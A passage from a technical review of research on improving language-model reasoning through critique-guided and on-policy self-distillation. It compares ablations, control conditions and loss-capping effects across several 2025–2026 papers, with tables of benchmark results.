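A generic sentence also did surprisingly well in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, which introduces CriticOPD. This method addresses a weakness of on-policy distillation seen in the first example, where the teacher accepted 418 because it followed from the student's earlier mistake. To measure this tendency, the researchers took 85 wrong attempts at problems the teacher could usually solve. The teacher got the right answer 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29% of the time when it continued from a point late in the student's attempt, and 35% of those continuations ended in the student's wrong answer. Yet the teacher could still find mistakes in the same attempts without an answer key. According to a judge model, 73% to 81% of the errors the teacher flagged were real.

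CriticOPD makes use of this ability. When the student gets a problem wrong, the teacher receives the reference answer and lists the errors in the attempt, with advice on how to fix each one. The student's text is cut off after the paragraph with the last listed error. The student then reads the critique and the answer, and writes a new ending. The teacher scores each token of this ending with the critique in its context, while the student's own probabilities are calculated without it. For a token $y_t$ that follows the text $h_t$, with critique $c$, teacher $\pi_T$ and student $\pi_\theta$, the training signal is

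$$A_t = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}}_{\text{ordinary distillation}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid h_t, c)}{\pi_T(y_t \mid h_t)}}_{\text{effect of the critique}}.$$

Suppose the student has written "17 × 4 = 78" and then writes "Wait". Suppose also that the student assigns that word a probability of 0.02, while the teacher assigns it 0.01 without the critique and 0.3 with it. Ordinary distillation gives ln 0.5, or −0.7, which discourages the student from correcting itself. The critique adds ln 30, or 3.4, bringing the total to +2.7. The researchers measured the same effect at 132 restart points by comparing an ending that corrected the error with one that continued it. The correction led by 0.24 per token without the critique and by 1.47 with it.

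A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 50.1 with ordinary on-policy distillation and 54.7 with CriticOPD over six mathematics tests and three training runs. The researchers then changed what the student and the teacher read at the restart, training each version once.

| Text at the restart | Average score |
|---|---|
| Critique and answer | 54.6 |
| Critique | 53.7 |
| Generic sentence | 53.1 |
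| Answer | 48.7 |
| No restart (ordinary on-policy distillation) | 50.2 |

Removing the critique lowers the score by 5.9 points, more than the method's whole gain, but this drop overstates the critique's value. The version without the critique still contains the bare answer, and it did worse than ordinary distillation. The paper's explanation is that the student jumps to the given answer without a corrected derivation, and so learns to state answers instead of working them out. When neither version contains the answer, the critique is only 0.6 points better than the generic sentence, which is close to the variation between runs.

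On its own, the generic request to check the reasoning preserved two thirds of the gain over ordinary distillation. The figure is 61% with three runs per version. The answer alone produced a much worse student, even though it contains far more information about the problem. Its value depended on the critique, and adding it to one raised the score by 0.9 points.

### What the generic sentence leaves in place

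The generic message in CriticOPD was "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." The appendix implies that only the wording changed. All versions used the same critic, so the student's text still ended right after the last error the critic had found, which would be "17 × 4 = 78" in the running example. The generic message is therefore probably not a true placebo, because advice to check the previous reasoning is much more useful when the mistake is in the last paragraph.

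So the generic version reveals where an error is, and the critic found that location with the help of the answer key. The restart also removes everything the student wrote after the error, and training covers only the new ending. The researchers didn't try a stricter placebo, which would keep the generic sentence but restart from a random paragraph.

Another of their ablations suggests that the restart point matters a good deal. They limited the critique to the first error, moved the restart to just after that error, and left out the answer. This version explained a specific error but scored 51.6, which is 1.6 points below the generic sentence with a restart after the last error. Each score comes from a single run, and the experiment changed the amount of feedback along with the restart point, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from either.

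The value of the critique's wording also depends on how much the student is allowed to write. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens per response, the full method led the generic version by 1.8 points over three runs. With half that limit, the generic version led by 0.5 points. Both students wrote responses of similar length on AIME problems, so the critique didn't simply teach the student to write longer answers.

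The main comparison has a more basic mismatch, because ordinary on-policy distillation doesn't use the answer key. A fairer baseline in the paper lets the teacher see the reference answer while it scores the student's original attempts. This student averaged 51.0, so about 3.6 points of CriticOPD's 4.6-point gain remain when both methods have the same teacher and the same answers. The teacher is also the critic, and its critique depends only on the problem, the attempt, the reference answer and what the teacher already knows. By the data-processing inequality, the critique adds no information to these, so the remaining 3.6 points are an effect of mechanism.

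CriticOPD can outperform ordinary distillation even when its feedback leaves out the answer. It did so by 2.5 points in one run with a 7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher from the OLMo family. However, the critic had access to the answer, and the method used the answer to decide which attempts were wrong.

### Corrected actions, reasons or both

The customer-service and shopping agents of Zeng and colleagues learned more from critiques than from corrected actions by the same expert. The full set of training conditions shows how much each part of the feedback contributed. In one of them, the student trained on the corrected action without seeing its own mistake, as if it had never made one. These are average success rates over the eight combinations of student and task:

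| Training target for a wrong step | Mistake visible to the student | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 42.8 |
| Corrected action | No | 51.2 |
| Corrected action | Yes | 52.5 |
| Critique | Yes | 57.4 |
| Critique, then corrected action | Yes | 59.5 |

Showing the student its mistake raised the average by only 1.3 points by itself, and it lowered the score in three of the eight combinations. Adding a critique to the corrected action raised the score by 7 points, whereas adding the corrected action to a critique raised it by only 2.

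The gains from the two kinds of text overlap heavily. Corrected actions alone raised the success rate by 9.7 points over the untrained students, and critiques alone raised it by 14.6. If these gains were independent, using both would have added about 24 points, but it added fewer than 17. Part of the overlap may not come from the feedback, because every trained student also practised its own correct steps. The experiment has no student trained on those steps alone, which would be a better baseline than an untrained one.

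The rest of the overlap probably comes from critiques that reveal the right action. The expert is told to write one sentence about what went wrong, followed by "Instead:" and the exact action to take. The example sentence in the instructions is "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color", which makes the right action obvious.

The paper is slightly ambiguous about what the critique contains. Its appendix describes the expert's whole analysis as the critique and the text after "Instead:" as the corrected action, so read literally, the critique includes the corrected action. But according to the main text, students in the critique condition never trained on the corrected action, so Zeng and colleagues presumably removed it. If they didn't, the critique condition contained everything in the correction condition and more.

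Explanations of mistakes don't always help. In *No Need for Explanations* (2025), Alazraki and colleagues put wrong answers next to right ones in models' prompts. The models did better on mathematics when the prompts didn't explain what was wrong, and the researchers suggest that explanations constrain a model too much. This result is about examples in a prompt, which don't change the model's weights. The models could also compare each wrong answer with a right one, which may be enough for a capable model to find the mistake. The agents in Zeng and colleagues' critique condition couldn't make that comparison.

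### What the expert has to know

Zeng and colleagues also varied the expert's knowledge and instructions separately, testing all four combinations. The detailed instructions described typical mistakes, such as changing the wrong order or skipping a required confirmation. The table shows the three smaller students' average success on customer service, which started at 38.2%. All three trained on both critiques and corrected actions.

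| | Minimal instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert without privileged information | 44.5 | 45.5 |
| Expert with privileged information | 50.3 | 53.0 |

Privileged information added 5.8 points with minimal instructions and 7.5 with detailed ones. The detailed instructions added 1 to 3 points. With detailed instructions, about half of the total gain over the untrained students therefore depended on facts that neither the student nor an ordinary expert would have.

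Without those facts, the weakest student lost 12.4 points and the strongest lost 2.6. This difference fits the idea that the information in a critique depends on what the student can already do, though the expert also reviewed different mistakes from each student.

We can't credit all of the 7.5 points to better critiques. The expert uses the privileged information to decide which steps are wrong, explain the mistakes and choose the corrected actions. An expert without this information may flag a good step, and then both the critique and the correction are misleading.

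The experiment can't separate these effects because it didn't train any students only on the uninformed expert's corrected actions. With the informed expert and the mistake visible, corrected actions alone averaged 48.0, and adding critiques raised that by 5.0 points. With the uninformed expert, corrected actions and critiques together averaged 45.5. If corrected actions alone would have averaged about 40.5 with that expert, critiques are just as valuable when the expert has no special knowledge. If they would have averaged 45, the critiques' advantage comes almost entirely from privileged information.

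### Critiques on top of a reward

A similar question about the baseline arises in reinforcement learning. A student trained with GRPO on right-or-wrong verdicts learns only whether its answers are correct, while one that also receives critiques can draw on whatever the critic knows.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with critiques from a Qwen model almost 30 times its size. The student attempts a problem, reads the critique and tries again. One of their methods uses the second attempt, weighted by its reward, to train the student to answer the original problem directly. Another adds predicting the critique as a task during reinforcement learning, much as in Critique Fine-Tuning.

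They compared both methods with two forms of GRPO. The usual form has no critiques. The other puts the critique in the student's context before the second attempt and rewards both attempts. The table gives success rates after training on the first attempt, without critiques.

| Task | GRPO, no critiques | GRPO, critiques in context | Training on second attempts | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
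| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path (grid puzzles) | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix (grid puzzles) | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH-500, first training set | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH-500, second training set | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

Only the GRPO students with critiques in context had the same source of information as the students trained by the new methods. On two of the puzzles, those critiques did not improve the first attempt, because the student learned to use feedback but not to solve the puzzle without it. With the same critic, the new methods more than doubled the first attempt's success rate, so the mechanism had a very large effect. The exception was Binary Matrix, where putting critiques in the context produced nearly the whole gain. In mathematics, all the differences were much smaller.

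The content of critiques also matters. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, training on second attempts worked less well on both Knights and Knaves and MATH-500. With GRPO on Knights and Knaves, the same change made little difference to first attempts. The critiques' content therefore helped the student's first attempts on these puzzles only when the training method could pass it on.

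The critic didn't see the reference answer but could often work it out. In one sample critique for Shortest Path, it lists every square on the route from the start to the destination, and the student's second attempt follows that route. In another sample critique, it corrects the student's final addition and gives the sum, which is the answer. In a critique for Knights and Knaves, it points out circular reasoning and suggests a method without revealing who is lying. For the puzzles with leaked answers, the student partly learns from a larger model's demonstrations. Song and colleagues didn't train a student directly on the larger model's solutions, so it isn't clear whether critiques transferred its knowledge better.

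Their tests of the training method are easier to interpret because the source of the critiques stayed the same. Suppose a critique raises the student's success rate on a problem to 95%. In a group of eight second attempts, all eight will be correct 66% of the time. When that happens, the student learns nothing from them under GRPO, which compares the attempts only with one another. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts, so a correct second attempt counts as an improvement whenever some first attempts failed. This gave better results on both tasks they tested.

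### The same critic for every method

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques only where the reward gives no signal. The student makes eight attempts at a problem, and if they all fail, a critic summarises what went wrong. The student then makes eight new attempts with this feedback, and repeats the process once if necessary. If only some of the new attempts succeed, ordinary GRPO can learn from the contrast between them. If they all succeed, a separate loss trains the student to prefer them to the earlier failures.

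A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 68.4 with this method and 61.2 with GRPO across eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the critiques, while the GRPO student had only the answer check, so the two students didn't have access to the same information. However, Li and colleagues also trained students with several critique-based methods using different critics, including a frozen copy of the student's own starting model.

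| Method | Student's starting model as critic | GPT-4o as critic |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO (a form of self-distillation) | 60.1 | 61.5 |
| Predicting critiques, as in Song and colleagues | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Critique-GRPO | 61.4 | 63.7 |
| MulFeRL | 65.6 | 68.4 |

All four methods beat GRPO's 61.2 with GPT-4o as the critic, but the first three lost their advantage when the student's starting model replaced it. Their gains over a plain reward in these experiments therefore came mostly from GPT-4o's knowledge. MulFeRL kept 4.4 of its 7.1-point advantage, even though the replacement critic added no outside information beyond the answer check. That critic starts out as the same model as the student and, by the paper's definition, receives the problem, the attempts and their rewards.

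Bad critiques can cancel the benefit. With a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, MulFeRL scored 61.3, level with GRPO, and the other three methods scored between 57.9 and 58.4. The placement of a critique also has some effect. MulFeRL inserts the feedback into a fixed slot at the start of the student's reasoning. When Li and colleagues put the same feedback in an ordinary prompt instead, a 7-billion-parameter student lost 1 point on MATH-500 and 3.3 on AIME 2024, though the second difference is only one problem.

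The experiments don't separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of the extra attempts that come with them. MulFeRL gives the student up to 16 extra attempts at its hardest problems, and extra attempts can help even without feedback. If the student solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 66% of the time, but another 16 attempts without critiques would include at least one success 56% of the time. The ablation that removes the critiques also removes these extra attempts. A run with the same number of attempts and an empty feedback slot would show how many of the 4.4 points come from the critiques.

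## Changing what a self-distillation teacher is shown

On-policy self-distillation seems to offer a cleaner test of content than adding critiques to a reward. The student and the teacher are the same model, so the extra text in the teacher's context should be the only source of signal. An experimenter can replace that text without changing the student, the number of attempts or the training method.

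As in other on-policy distillation, the student first writes a response $y$ to a problem $x$. The teacher then reads the problem, the response and some extra text $z$, and gives a probability to every possible next token at each position. Finally, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb E_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

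Here $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. A common choice is the KL divergence, which sums $p_T(v) \ln\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$ over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities.

Suppose that after "17 × 4 =" the student gives 68 a probability of 0.2, 78 a probability of 0.6, and everything else 0.2. With the worked solution in its context, the teacher might give 68 a probability of 0.9, 78 a probability of 0.05, and everything else 0.05. If we treat "everything else" as a single token, the divergence is about 1.16, and reducing it makes the student more likely to answer 68. If the experimenter deletes the worked solution, the two distributions are identical, so the loss is zero and training doesn't change the student.

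### Reference solutions and error messages

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced OPSD, the version that uses reference solutions. The teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model. It reads the reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, then scores the student's response. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 competitions.

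| Student | Before training | SFT on the solutions | GRPO (best checkpoint) | OPSD (best checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 |

SFT and OPSD used the same problems and solutions, but the gap of 5 to 8 points between them may not be purely a mechanism effect, because the OPSD teacher had an advantage besides seeing the reference solution. Qwen3 models can answer directly or in a thinking mode, where they first write a long chain of reasoning. In OPSD the student answered directly, while the teacher scored its response in thinking mode. Zhao and colleagues chose this pairing because it gave the strongest signal on mathematical tokens and the best results. With this pairing, the student and teacher would give different probabilities even without a reference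 solution.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) instead gave the teacher feedback from the environment. In their method, SDPO, the extra text for a programming problem can include error messages, failed tests and a correct solution from one of the student's other attempts. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. They also compared several kinds of extra text in shorter training runs:

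| What the teacher reads | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A correct attempt, if there is one | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, and the attempt it is about to score | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Once the teacher had a correct attempt, error messages didn't help it solve more problems, but they raised the student's final accuracy by 5.7 points. Showing the teacher the student's whole attempt in advance lowered the student's accuracy by 3.8 points. Hübotter and colleagues found that this biased the teacher toward the attempt. The teacher's own solutions produced the same test output as the student's attempt 30% of the time, compared with 10% when it hadn't seen the attempt.

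They also averaged SDPO's token scores into one number per attempt, which removes the differences between tokens but keeps the richer feedback. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so both the content and the form of the feedback seem to contribute.

However, all these results come from problems that the student had trained on. Training used half of each problem's tests, and the evaluation used all of them. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, instead divided the problems into training and test sets. On the unseen problems, GRPO raised the accuracy of three models by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO lowered it by 0.5 to 9.9 points. The comparison of feedback types is still useful for someone who wants to solve a particular set of problems, but it provides little evidence about which feedback makes a model better at programming.

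### The model's own majority solution

The most direct test of the extra text is in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026). Its method, CANON, doesn't use an answer key. The model solves each problem 32 times and takes the most common answer. CANON then shows a frozen copy of the model the most confident solution that reached that answer, and the copy scores all 32 attempts, including those with a different answer.

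Gkountouras and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 83 problems from the AMC mathematics competition and tested it on the same problems. They repeated this on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In both experiments, they varied only the teacher's extra text.

| What the teacher reads | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.0 | 43.9 |
| A placeholder with no content | 66.6 | 44.8 |
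| The majority answer | 69.5 | 47.2 |
| The majority solution to another problem | 69.9 | 47.7 |
| The majority solution | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| A verified solution | 76.9 | 62.5 |

The placeholder is an important control because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when their rewards are random. Here the placeholder had almost no effect, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the gain. On AMC, an unrelated solution produced 3.9 points of the 10.5-point gain, and the other 6.6 points required a solution to the right problem. The answer alone worked no better than an unrelated solution, so most of the gain came from the reasoning.

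The majority solution came from the student, so it added no outside knowledge. Replacing it with a verified solution gained 0.4 points on AMC, where the model's majority vote was already right on 83% of problems. On GPQA, where the vote was right on 62%, verified solutions added almost 8 points. Some of that gain may be memorisation, because the model was tested on the same questions it trained on, and a verified solution reveals the correct option. After training on a separate pool of 339 problems, the two versions scored 41.7 and 42.4 on AIME 2024, a difference too small to be meaningful with 30 test problems.

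Wrong majority votes lowered accuracy less than one might expect. Gkountouras and colleagues pooled 1,493 results on individual problems from three models. Accuracy rose by 21.5 points where the most common answer was right but had less than half the votes. It fell by 3.0 points where the most common answer was wrong and had at least half the votes, but there were only 41 such cases.

SFT on the same majority solutions reached only 67.4 on AMC, 9.1 points below CANON's self-distillation. SFT also trained on less text, with one solution per problem compared with CANON's 32 attempts. But another method that fine-tunes on majority-approved attempts did no better, at 66.5, and CANON still scored 73.0 when the teacher ignored attempts that disagreed with the majority. The same content therefore added about 1 point with SFT and 10 with self-distillation, while self-distillation without the content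 added less than 1. By the definitions used here, CANON's advantage comes from both information and mechanism.

### Six versions of the same solution

CANON changes the answer and the reasoning together in some of its comparisons. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, kept the answer fixed. Their dataset, AMPLE-MATH, has 5,319 problems with six references for each, ranging from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace of about 4,900 tokens. They also trained some students with no reference and others with another problem's answer.

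They used the OPSD recipe, in which a teacher in thinking mode scores direct responses. The table shows how much a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on 384 new problems when it answered in thinking mode. The model scored about 80% before training.

| What the teacher reads | Average length (tokens) | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.7 (0.1 to 3.3) |
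| Answer only | 13 | 2.4 (0.9 to 4.0) |
| The central method | 76 | 2.2 (0.3 to 4.0) |
| Key steps | 284 | 2.8 (0.7 to 4.9) |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.1 (1.5 to 4.7) |
| Summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.5 (0.7 to 4.4) |
| Full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.4 (0.9 to 3.9) |

A teacher shown no reference still produced more than half of the largest gain, and longer references weren't consistently better. Showing the teacher the polished solution beat showing it no reference by 1.3 points, with an interval of 0.2 to 2.4, but the difference isn't significant after correcting for the six comparisons. On the three competitions, measured halfway through training, the student gained an average of 4.1 points when the teacher saw no reference, 4.9 when it saw the polished solution, and 2.3 when it saw the full trace.

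The content still matters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced either the polished solutions or the key steps with texts of similar length about other problems, including those problems' answers, accuracy fell by about 2 points, back to roughly the level of the student without a reference. Each comparison used one training run, but the interval for each drop excluded zero.

How much a reference helped also varied with the model and the stage of training. In SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, full traces added 2.0 points over no reference after 50 training steps. After 100 steps, accuracy had fallen below its starting level whether students were trained with full traces, bare answers or no reference, though it fell less with full traces. Comparing only the later checkpoint with the untrained model would therefore have hidden the benefit of the reference.

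### Why training works without a reference

These results seem to conflict. In CANON, a contentless placeholder gained 0.6 points on AMC, about 6% of the full gain, whereas in AMPLE-MATH, training without any reference produced 58% of the best gain. The obvious explanation is thinking mode. CANON's student and teacher both answer without it, so their probabilities stay nearly the same when the teacher is shown a placeholder. In AMPLE-MATH, only the teacher uses thinking mode, so the student can still learn from the teacher without the reference.

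Adhinarta and colleagues tested this by varying the teacher's mode and its reference separately. The table shows the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model over four training runs, on the same three competitions, when it answered directly. The model scored 19.3 before training.

| What the teacher reads | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher in direct mode |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
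| No solution | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2 | 19.1 |

Teachers in thinking mode produced large gains whether or not they were shown a correct solution. In direct mode, none of the three teachers helped much. Students with thinking teachers also began to imitate thinking mode when asked for a direct answer. They wrote a long first-person chain of reasoning, then the marker that normally closes the thinking section, then a clean solution. The marker appeared in up to 70% of responses, and responses grew to between 2.7 and 5.8 times their original length. The untrained model and the GRPO students never produced the marker.

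Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, shows a similar pattern. It gained 3.6 points when it was its own teacher and 13.8 when taught by a separately trained thinking model from the same family. So for direct answers, the student gains mainly by learning to think before it answers, which the model already did in its other mode.

The explanation is less certain for tests in thinking mode, which Zhang and colleagues used for their main results. In such tests, Adhinarta and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter student gained up to 7.4 points with a thinking teacher and up to 6.1 with a direct one. The 8-billion-parameter student improved by 1.4 points even when its teacher had neither thinking mode nor a reference, although its loss should have started at zero. Part of that gain may come from reporting the checkpoint that scored best on the test problems. Zhang and colleagues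 used fixed checkpoints, so such selection doesn't explain their results. Training their student with a direct teacher and no reference would be the decisive test.

Another control removes the difference by putting both copies in thinking mode. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues tried this in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a teacher shown correct solutions. The student scored 49.2 on AIME 2024, slightly below its starting score of 49.9, compared with 55.4 when only the teacher used thinking mode. This fits the explanation, but putting the student in thinking mode also changed its training responses, not just whether the two modes matched. Zhang and colleagues found that switching from short direct responses to long thinking ones turned gains into losses in both model families, with the same teacher and references.

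### Solutions to other problems

Ichihara and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the solution has to match the problem. They gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it not to use that solution as a hint. With the 1.7-billion-parameter student and a thinking teacher, the average over the three competitions rose from 36.9 to 41.2. It rose to 40.5 with correct solutions to the actual problems and to 41.0 with no extra text.

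They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with both copies in direct mode, where the extra text really should be the only source of signal.

| What the teacher reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 18.7 |
| Only the problem | 0.8 |
| The correct answer | 15.3 |
| The correct solution | 23.1 |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1 |
| The same algebra solution every time | 28.5 |
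| That solution with an error and a wrong answer | 29.6 |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |

Ichihara and colleagues showed the teacher the same algebra solution throughout training, and this produced a larger gain than showing it the correct solution to each problem. Inserting an error did no harm. One solution can't contain the answers to thousands of different problems, so information about each problem is a poor explanation for the improvement. They attribute it to the way a worked solution changes the teacher's behaviour. They trained each version only once, so the ranking of the better versions is uncertain.

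Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found much the same thing with direct teachers and also tested thinking teachers with and without a reference. These are average scores on four mathematics tests, with students that always answered directly:

| Student | Before training | Thinking teacher, correct solution | Thinking teacher, no solution | Direct teacher, correct solution | Direct teacher, another problem's solution |
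|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 25.3 | 36.1 | 32.0 | 24.4 | 34.3 |
| 4 billion | 35.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 44.5 |
| 8 billion | 35.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 | 59.5 | 67.6 |

Showing a thinking teacher the correct solution added 4 points for the smallest student and 9 for the middle one but nothing for the largest. So information can matter in this setup, but it didn't consistently. When Shrestha and Tessier trained on science questions instead, the reference gave no overall benefit, and the smallest student did better on all three science tests without it.

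With a direct teacher, the wrong solution beat the correct one at every size. The gains over the untrained models are harder to interpret, because Shrestha and Tessier discouraged repetition in these students' outputs at test time but not in the untrained models'. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two solutions, since both groups of students had the same setting.

Shrestha and Tessier measured the teacher's probabilities with and without the correct solution as a reference. On mathematics problems, the reference accounted for 46% of the initial difference between teacher and student, along the direction of that difference. The reference therefore affected the large student's teacher even though the student didn't benefit, since a change in the teacher's probabilities isn't necessarily useful to the student.

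### A possible problem with the loss

A second conflict is with CANON, which also uses direct mode throughout but scored 6.6 points higher with the correct problem's solution than with another problem's. One difference is that CANON's solutions come from the student. Shrestha and Tessier found that a trace written by the 8-billion-parameter student's own base model worked better than the dataset's solution, scoring 69.4 against 61.1 on AIME 2024. A trace from a 32-billion-parameter model scored 63.3. Like the results of Hou and colleagues with SFT, this suggests that familiar reasoning is easier to learn from.

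The loss may matter more than what the teacher is shown. Zhao and colleagues noticed that stylistic words, such as connectives, contributed more to the divergence than mathematical tokens, so they capped each vocabulary entry's contribution. CANON uses a different divergence without a cap. Ichihara and colleagues and Shrestha and Tessier used caps of one millionth or one ten-millionth for their direct teachers.

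Taken literally, the capped formula no longer measures the distance between the two distributions. Suppose teacher and student both give two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the student then drifts to 0.61 and 0.39. The first token contributes −0.0099 to the loss and the second +0.0101. Without a cap, the total is slightly positive, so training pulls the student back toward the teacher. With a cap of one millionth, the second contribution shrinks to one millionth and the total is about −0.0099. This is lower than the loss when the two matched, so training pushes the student further away, toward ever greater certainty.

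This would explain why accuracy fell to 0.8% when the teacher saw only the problem, although the loss should have started at zero. It also fits Shrestha and Tessier's finding that the student's predictions became much less varied with direct teachers, in almost the same way whether the references were correct or mismatched. If much of the effect comes from making the student more certain, the content of the reference might matter less than whether it keeps the process under control. This is an inference from the published formula, and an experiment that changed only the cap could test it.

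With thinking teachers, the usual cap of about 0.05 is high enough to prevent this runaway effect near the teacher's distribution, but it may still filter out corrections. When the teacher raises the probability of 68 from 0.2 to 0.9, the contribution is 1.35, which is far above the cap, and a capped term gives the student no push toward 68. If the teacher raises "Wait" from 0.002 to 0.02, the contribution is only 0.046, so the student can learn from it. The cap could therefore remove some of the clearest information in a reference and keep small changes of style, which is the opposite of its purpose. It doesn't remove all of the information, since the correct solution added 9 points for Shrestha and Tessier's middle student with a cap of 0.06.

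### How a better-informed teacher can do harm

Adhinarta and colleagues found that giving a thinking teacher the correct solution lowered their 8-billion-parameter student's direct-answer accuracy from 44.6 to 33.1. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar loss. When their Qwen student answered directly, it scored 10.8 points lower after training with full traces than after training without a reference, and 5.3 points lower than after training with only the answer.

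One explanation is that a teacher with the solution in its context doesn't need to check its work. Suppose the student gets 17 × 4 right 60% of the time, and checking lets it correct three quarters of its mistakes, which raises its accuracy to 90%. A teacher shown "17 × 4 = 68" gives a low probability to "Wait, let me check the carry", because the answer is already in its context. If the student learns to skip the check, its accuracy falls back to 60%, since it won't have the solution at test time. Adhinarta and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which this kind of training suppressed words such as "wait" and "perhaps", shortened responses and made models worse at correcting themselves.

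Responses can get shorter without becoming less accurate. Hübotter and colleagues compare two responses to a chemistry question. The model trained with GRPO used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times and got the answer wrong, while the one trained with SDPO used 764 tokens and got it right. Across their science and tool-use tasks, SDPO's responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, usually with higher accuracy.

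But gains on the training subject may not carry over to other tasks. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with SDPO on one of four sciences, its average accuracy on the other sciences and tool use fell by 7.1 to 16.6 points, whereas GRPO raised it by about 1 point. For example, SDPO training on chemistry raised accuracy on new chemistry questions from 41.3 to 77.7 but lowered accuracy on materials science from 59.0 to 36.0. These results are consistent with a loss of general reasoning habits, though they don't show that less checking was the cause.

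Zhang and colleagues tested the role of hesitation more directly. In their Qwen model, every type of reference lowered the average probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check" where the student had used them. This happened both with direct responses, where training helped, and with thinking responses, where it hurt. When they removed or reduced the loss at those words, accuracy didn't improve and the student used the words about as often as before.

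So penalties on individual words probably don't explain the whole effect. But the test wasn't conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues ran it with direct responses, where training already helped. It also covered only places where the student had written one of the words, and a student can learn not to hesitate from other places where the teacher would continue without hesitating.

Their measurements suggest another reason for the harm. A teacher with the full trace scored correct responses more favourably than incorrect ones when the student answered directly, but did the opposite when the student used thinking mode. A complete solution may help a teacher judge a short attempt but mislead it about a long one that takes a different route. When they looked at only the first 1,024 tokens of the thinking responses, the types of reference differed less, so these measurements partly depend on how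 much of the response the teacher scores.

Some of the apparent harm from showing the teacher a reference solution may be only a smaller benefit. A thinking teacher without a solution trains the student to reason at length, and a teacher that sees one may do so less. In Zhang and colleagues' direct-answer tests, the students that did best also wrote the longest responses, but the ranking reversed when the researchers graded only about the first 4,000 tokens.

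Shortening the reference had a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues cut each full trace to the length of a shorter reference, which removed the later reasoning and the final answer. Accuracy rose by about 8 to 11 points in direct-answer mode but did not clearly change in thinking mode. Removing information therefore helped mainly in the mode where the student had not yet learned to reason at length.

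## The same reference solution rewritten as a critique

An experimenter can also keep the reference solution's content and change only its form, by having a critic rewrite it as comments on the student's own attempt. If the critic adds no knowledge of its own, any benefit counts as an effect of the feedback mechanism.

### One student, three signals

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and 282 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong. One version of the student trained with GRPO on right-or-wrong rewards. Two others trained by self-distillation, one with the dataset's reference solution in the teacher's context and the other with a critique. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, wrote the critiques from the problem, the reference solution and the student's attempt. It copied the student's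 correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step and finished the solution in the student's notation.

The table gives results on 30 new problems, with 12 responses to each.

| Training signal | Average accuracy | Majority vote correct | At least one response correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 19.72 | 26.67 | 76.67 |
| Reference solution | 30.56 | 43.33 | 86.67 |
| Critique | 35.83 | 56.67 | 90.00 |

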